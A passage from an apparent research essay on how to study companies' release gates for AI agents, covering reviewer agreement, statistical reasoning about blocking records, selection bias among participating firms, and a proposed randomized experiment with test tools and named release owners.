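Observed agreement was 0.90 and chance agreement was about 0.52, so kappa was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In another comparison, the panels saw different selections of files for most of the projects. Only 11 of 22 levels matched, and kappa fell to 0.09. The judges still mostly agreed when both panels rated a capability, but a panel that had not seen the relevant file gave no rating, and one missing rating could keep the agent at a lower level.

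So in a study of gates, both reviewers need the same records, and they must mark "the company didn't show us" separately from "this doesn't exist". Otherwise they could count a company that has a gate as having none because a document was missing.

Agreement also depended on the question. Naik and colleagues scored how consistently the judges identified a shortfall, from 0 to 1. The score was 0.88 for whether the agent ran code in isolation and 0.82 for whether it controlled actions with real effects, but only 0.42 for whether it kept untrusted text apart from its instructions and 0.25 for whether it reported errors. Reviewers of gates should easily agree on whether an approval predates a release. They will probably disagree more often about whether a junior manager could really have refused a launch that the chief executive wanted. They should therefore score each part of the gate separately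 and publish their agreement on each.

All the judges in these comparisons came from one model family, and Naik and colleagues used no human raters, so the agreement shows only that the judges are consistent. AgentStripes also rates how an agent is built, not how a company decides to release it, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well reviewers would rate release gates.

### A gate that has never blocked anything

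Some companies will have criteria, test results and signatures for every release but no refusals. How suspicious this is depends on the number of releases. Suppose one version in ten has a fault serious enough to block release, and the gate catches every such fault. The chance of no refusals in 20 releases is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, which is unremarkable. Over 100 releases the chance is about 0.003%, so 100 approvals in a row would suggest that such faults are rarer than one in ten, that the gate misses them, or that the team repairs them before it asks for approval.

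Auditing presents the same difficulty. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) describes a remarkable one-year improvement in the largest audit firms' official inspection results. Either better audits or less demanding inspections could explain the improvement.

Reviewers can look for failed tests in the days before each approval, since a gate can hold back a version without a formal refusal. They can also rerun the gate's tests on a version that later caused trouble. If it passes easily, the tests don't cover the fault that caused the trouble.

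The most direct check is for the researchers to submit a deliberately broken version, such as a refund agent that pays forbidden refunds. A senior executive would have to agree, and the version must stay in a copy of the live system. If the gate approves it, that single attempt is good evidence that the gate is failing. If the gate catches three broken versions out of three, it could still, at 95% confidence, be missing up to 63% of such faults. Similarly, under the PCAOB standard, auditors ordinarily need less evidence to conclude that a financial control is failing than that it works.

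### What a count of blocking records would show

A firm has a "blocking record" if it can show that someone held a release because the release missed a written criterion. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the hidden-controls explanation predicts blocking records at 70% of large firms and the low-priority explanation predicts them at 20%. Suppose reviewers then visit ten large firms and find blocking records at four.

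If each firm has a record with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of finding records at exactly k of n firms is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k firms from n. That number is the same under both explanations, so it cancels when we divide one chance by the other:

(0.2 / 0.7)⁴ × (0.8 / 0.3)⁶ ≈ 0.00666 × 359.6 ≈ 2.4

The result favours the low-priority explanation by about 2.4 to 1. This is weak evidence, because if one more firm had blocking records, making five of the ten, the odds would favour hidden controls by about 3.9 to 1.

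With 12 of 30 firms, the share is still 40%, but both exponents are three times as large. The ratio is therefore 2.396 cubed, or about 14 to 1 in favour of low priority. These odds assume that the reader initially thought both explanations equally likely. Someone who had thought hidden controls three times as likely would now favour low priority by about 4.6 to 1.

Even 14 to 1 doesn't mean that low priority is a good explanation of the result, as the chance of each exact count shows.

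| Assumed share of firms with blocking records | Chance of exactly 4 in 10 | Chance of exactly 12 in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (hidden controls) | 3.7% | 0.05% |
| 20% (low priority) | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| 40% (neither prediction) | 25% | 15% |

A result of 12 in 30 would be very unlikely under either explanation, though less so under low priority. It would be about 23 times as likely under a predicted rate of 40% as under low priority.

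A mix of causes could easily produce such a result. Suppose the hidden-controls explanation is right for 12 of the 30 firms, all technology companies, and the low-priority explanation is right for the other 18. The expected number of blocking records is 12 × 0.7 + 18 × 0.2 = 12. Each explanation would be correct for some firms, but both would appear wrong from the total. The researchers should therefore count different kinds of company separately. Before opening any files, they should also write down a range for each prediction, such as 50% to 90%, since neither explanation implies a single number.

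Low priority, immaturity and substitution all predict few blocking records, so a low count would not prove low priority either. Separating these explanations requires the experiment described below.

### Refusals and tidied records

The same 12 in 30 could come from firms that fit the low-priority prediction. Suppose the researchers invite 100 large firms, of which 20 have blocking records. If 12 of those 20 agree to take part, but only 18 of the other 80 do, the reviewers will find records at 12 of 30 firms, or 40%, twice the true share. Without information about the 70 firms that refused, the reviewers can say only that the share among all 100 is between 12% and 82%.

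Refusal on this scale is realistic. For *Does Management Matter?* (2011), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues offered free management consulting to 66 Indian textile firms, and 17 took part. Firms refused mainly because they thought they needed no help or that it would take too much of their senior managers' time. The researchers suspected that some also feared exposure of tax or regulatory irregularities. The firms that took part did not differ significantly from the rest in assets or management-practice scores, which is reassuring, but the researchers could check this only because they had data on both groups. A study of gates should at least ask firms that refuse why, and whether anyone there can stop a release.

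Companies might be more willing if they got something in return. BSIMM, a long-running assessment of how organisations secure their software, lets participants compare themselves with others. Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), the latest edition, covers 111 organisations. According to a Black Duck news release (2026), security professionals collect the data through detailed interviews and then analyse it in anonymous form. A confidential study can therefore recruit more than a hundred organisations, but a study of gates would need stronger evidence than interviews.

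Even at a company that agrees to take part, a team could write its criteria the week before the visit or show only its three best launches. Reviewers should therefore examine releases that predate the invitation, choose them only on arrival, and take dates from systems that the team can't edit. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them, and they may not give an opinion if a company restricts what they can examine. The study should likewise count a company as refusing if it won't let reviewers choose the releases.

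A company can also build something that only looks like a gate. Naik and colleagues give the example of an approval step that approves everything by default. That step would produce an approval for every release, so reviewers need to enter a refusal in a test copy and check whether the release stops.

### An experiment with two treatments

The second stage would recruit companies whose records show no complete gate. Researchers would sort them into sets of four with similar size, regulation and tasks, then randomly assign one company from each set to each of these groups:

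- no help beyond a review of its records;
- a ready-made test set, with a tool that runs it on every new version and stops those that miss the thresholds;
- a named owner, whom the chief executive authorises in writing to block releases;
- both the tool and the owner.

Economists have run similar experiments on firms. *Inference for Group Interaction Experiments* (2026) reanalyses one in which researchers sorted 159 firms into 53 matched sets of three. In each set, one firm received individual consulting, one received group consulting, and one received none. The researchers then scored the firms on 141 management practices. Firms that met in groups tended to end up with similar scores, so researchers studying gates should train each company separately.

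Automated gates already exist, so engineers could adapt one for a refund or booking agent. Each test set would have to fit the agent's task. After six months, reviewers would pick recent releases at random and check whether each had gone through a gate. The table gives four hypothetical results.

| No help | Tool only | Owner only | Both | What the share of companies using a gate would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
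| 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% | Immaturity: companies use a gate once they have a workable test |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% | Low priority: companies could already test, but nobody insisted on it |
| 20% | 25% | 25% | 60% | Both causes: most companies need a test and someone to enforce it |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | Neither cause, which leaves substitution as a possibility |

The first row has a second possible reading. A ready-made tool also saves work, so a company that knew how to test but would not spend the time might adopt it too. To reduce this problem, the researchers could pay for the same number of staff hours in all four groups. If the tool did not increase gating, immaturity could still be the explanation, because the test set might be too poor to use. This is most likely for agents such as the one that writes market reports.

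The owner treatment also both gives somebody the decision and shows employees that the chief executive cares about it. To separate these effects, the researchers should ask people at each company beforehand who could stop a release. If the treatment works mainly where nobody can name someone, the problem was a missing owner. If it works equally well where people already agree on a name, the decision had an owner but was too low a priority.

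To test whether other safeguards can substitute for a gate, the researchers could take agent versions that a gate had rejected and run them in a copy of the live system, with the company's other safeguards switched on. If a spending cap or a permission stops every forbidden refund, the gate was unnecessary for that fault. If the refunds go through, the company was wrong to rely on its safeguards. Counting gates can't settle the question, because an owner might add a gate that prevents nothing.

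When several causes operate together, the first may hide the next. In the Indian experiment, the consultants returned to each plant every two months and used a flow chart of questions to find out why it had not adopted the practices it lacked from a list of 38. They asked whether the managers had heard of the practice, whether the existing staff could carry it out, and whether the owner thought it would be profitable. At first, many practices were missing because the firms did not know of them or wrongly thought them unprofitable. Once the consultants had corrected this, other obstacles appeared, especially the owners' lack of time. Similarly, a company may discover only after it receives a test tool that nobody has the authority to enforce the results, so the researchers should record the reasons for not adopting a release gate throughout the six months.

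The experiment would need about 80 companies to test both treatments. By the sample-size formula used earlier for test runs, detecting a rise from 20% to 50% takes about 40 companies with a treatment and 40 without it. With four groups of 20, 40 companies would get the tool and 40 would get an owner, including 20 that get both. Showing that the two treatments together do more than the sum of their separate effects would take about 320 companies if that extra effect were also 30 percentage points, so an experiment with 80 could give only weak evidence of the pattern in the third row.

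Researchers should also recruit more firms than they need, because some may drop out. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment with an AI tool at 66 firms, five of which left early. Two other firms agreed to join but did not follow through with the random assignment.

Assigning teams within one company to different groups would be cheaper, but the teams would probably copy each other. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) report in *Do Management Interventions Last?* that the firms receiving full help spread the new practices to plants where the consultants had not worked. Adoption in those plants rose by 17.5 percentage points. Adoption in the comparison plants, which received only a month of diagnosis and recommendations, rose by 12 points. Reviewing a company's release records could have an effect similar to that diagnosis, prompting companies in the group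 without help to start building gates. The researchers could measure this by setting some companies aside and reading their records only at the end.

The gates might not last. When the researchers returned to India in 2017, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, most often because a new plant manager had arrived. A gate that depends on a named owner could be dropped for the same reason, so reviewers should examine the companies' releases again after some of the owners have changed jobs.
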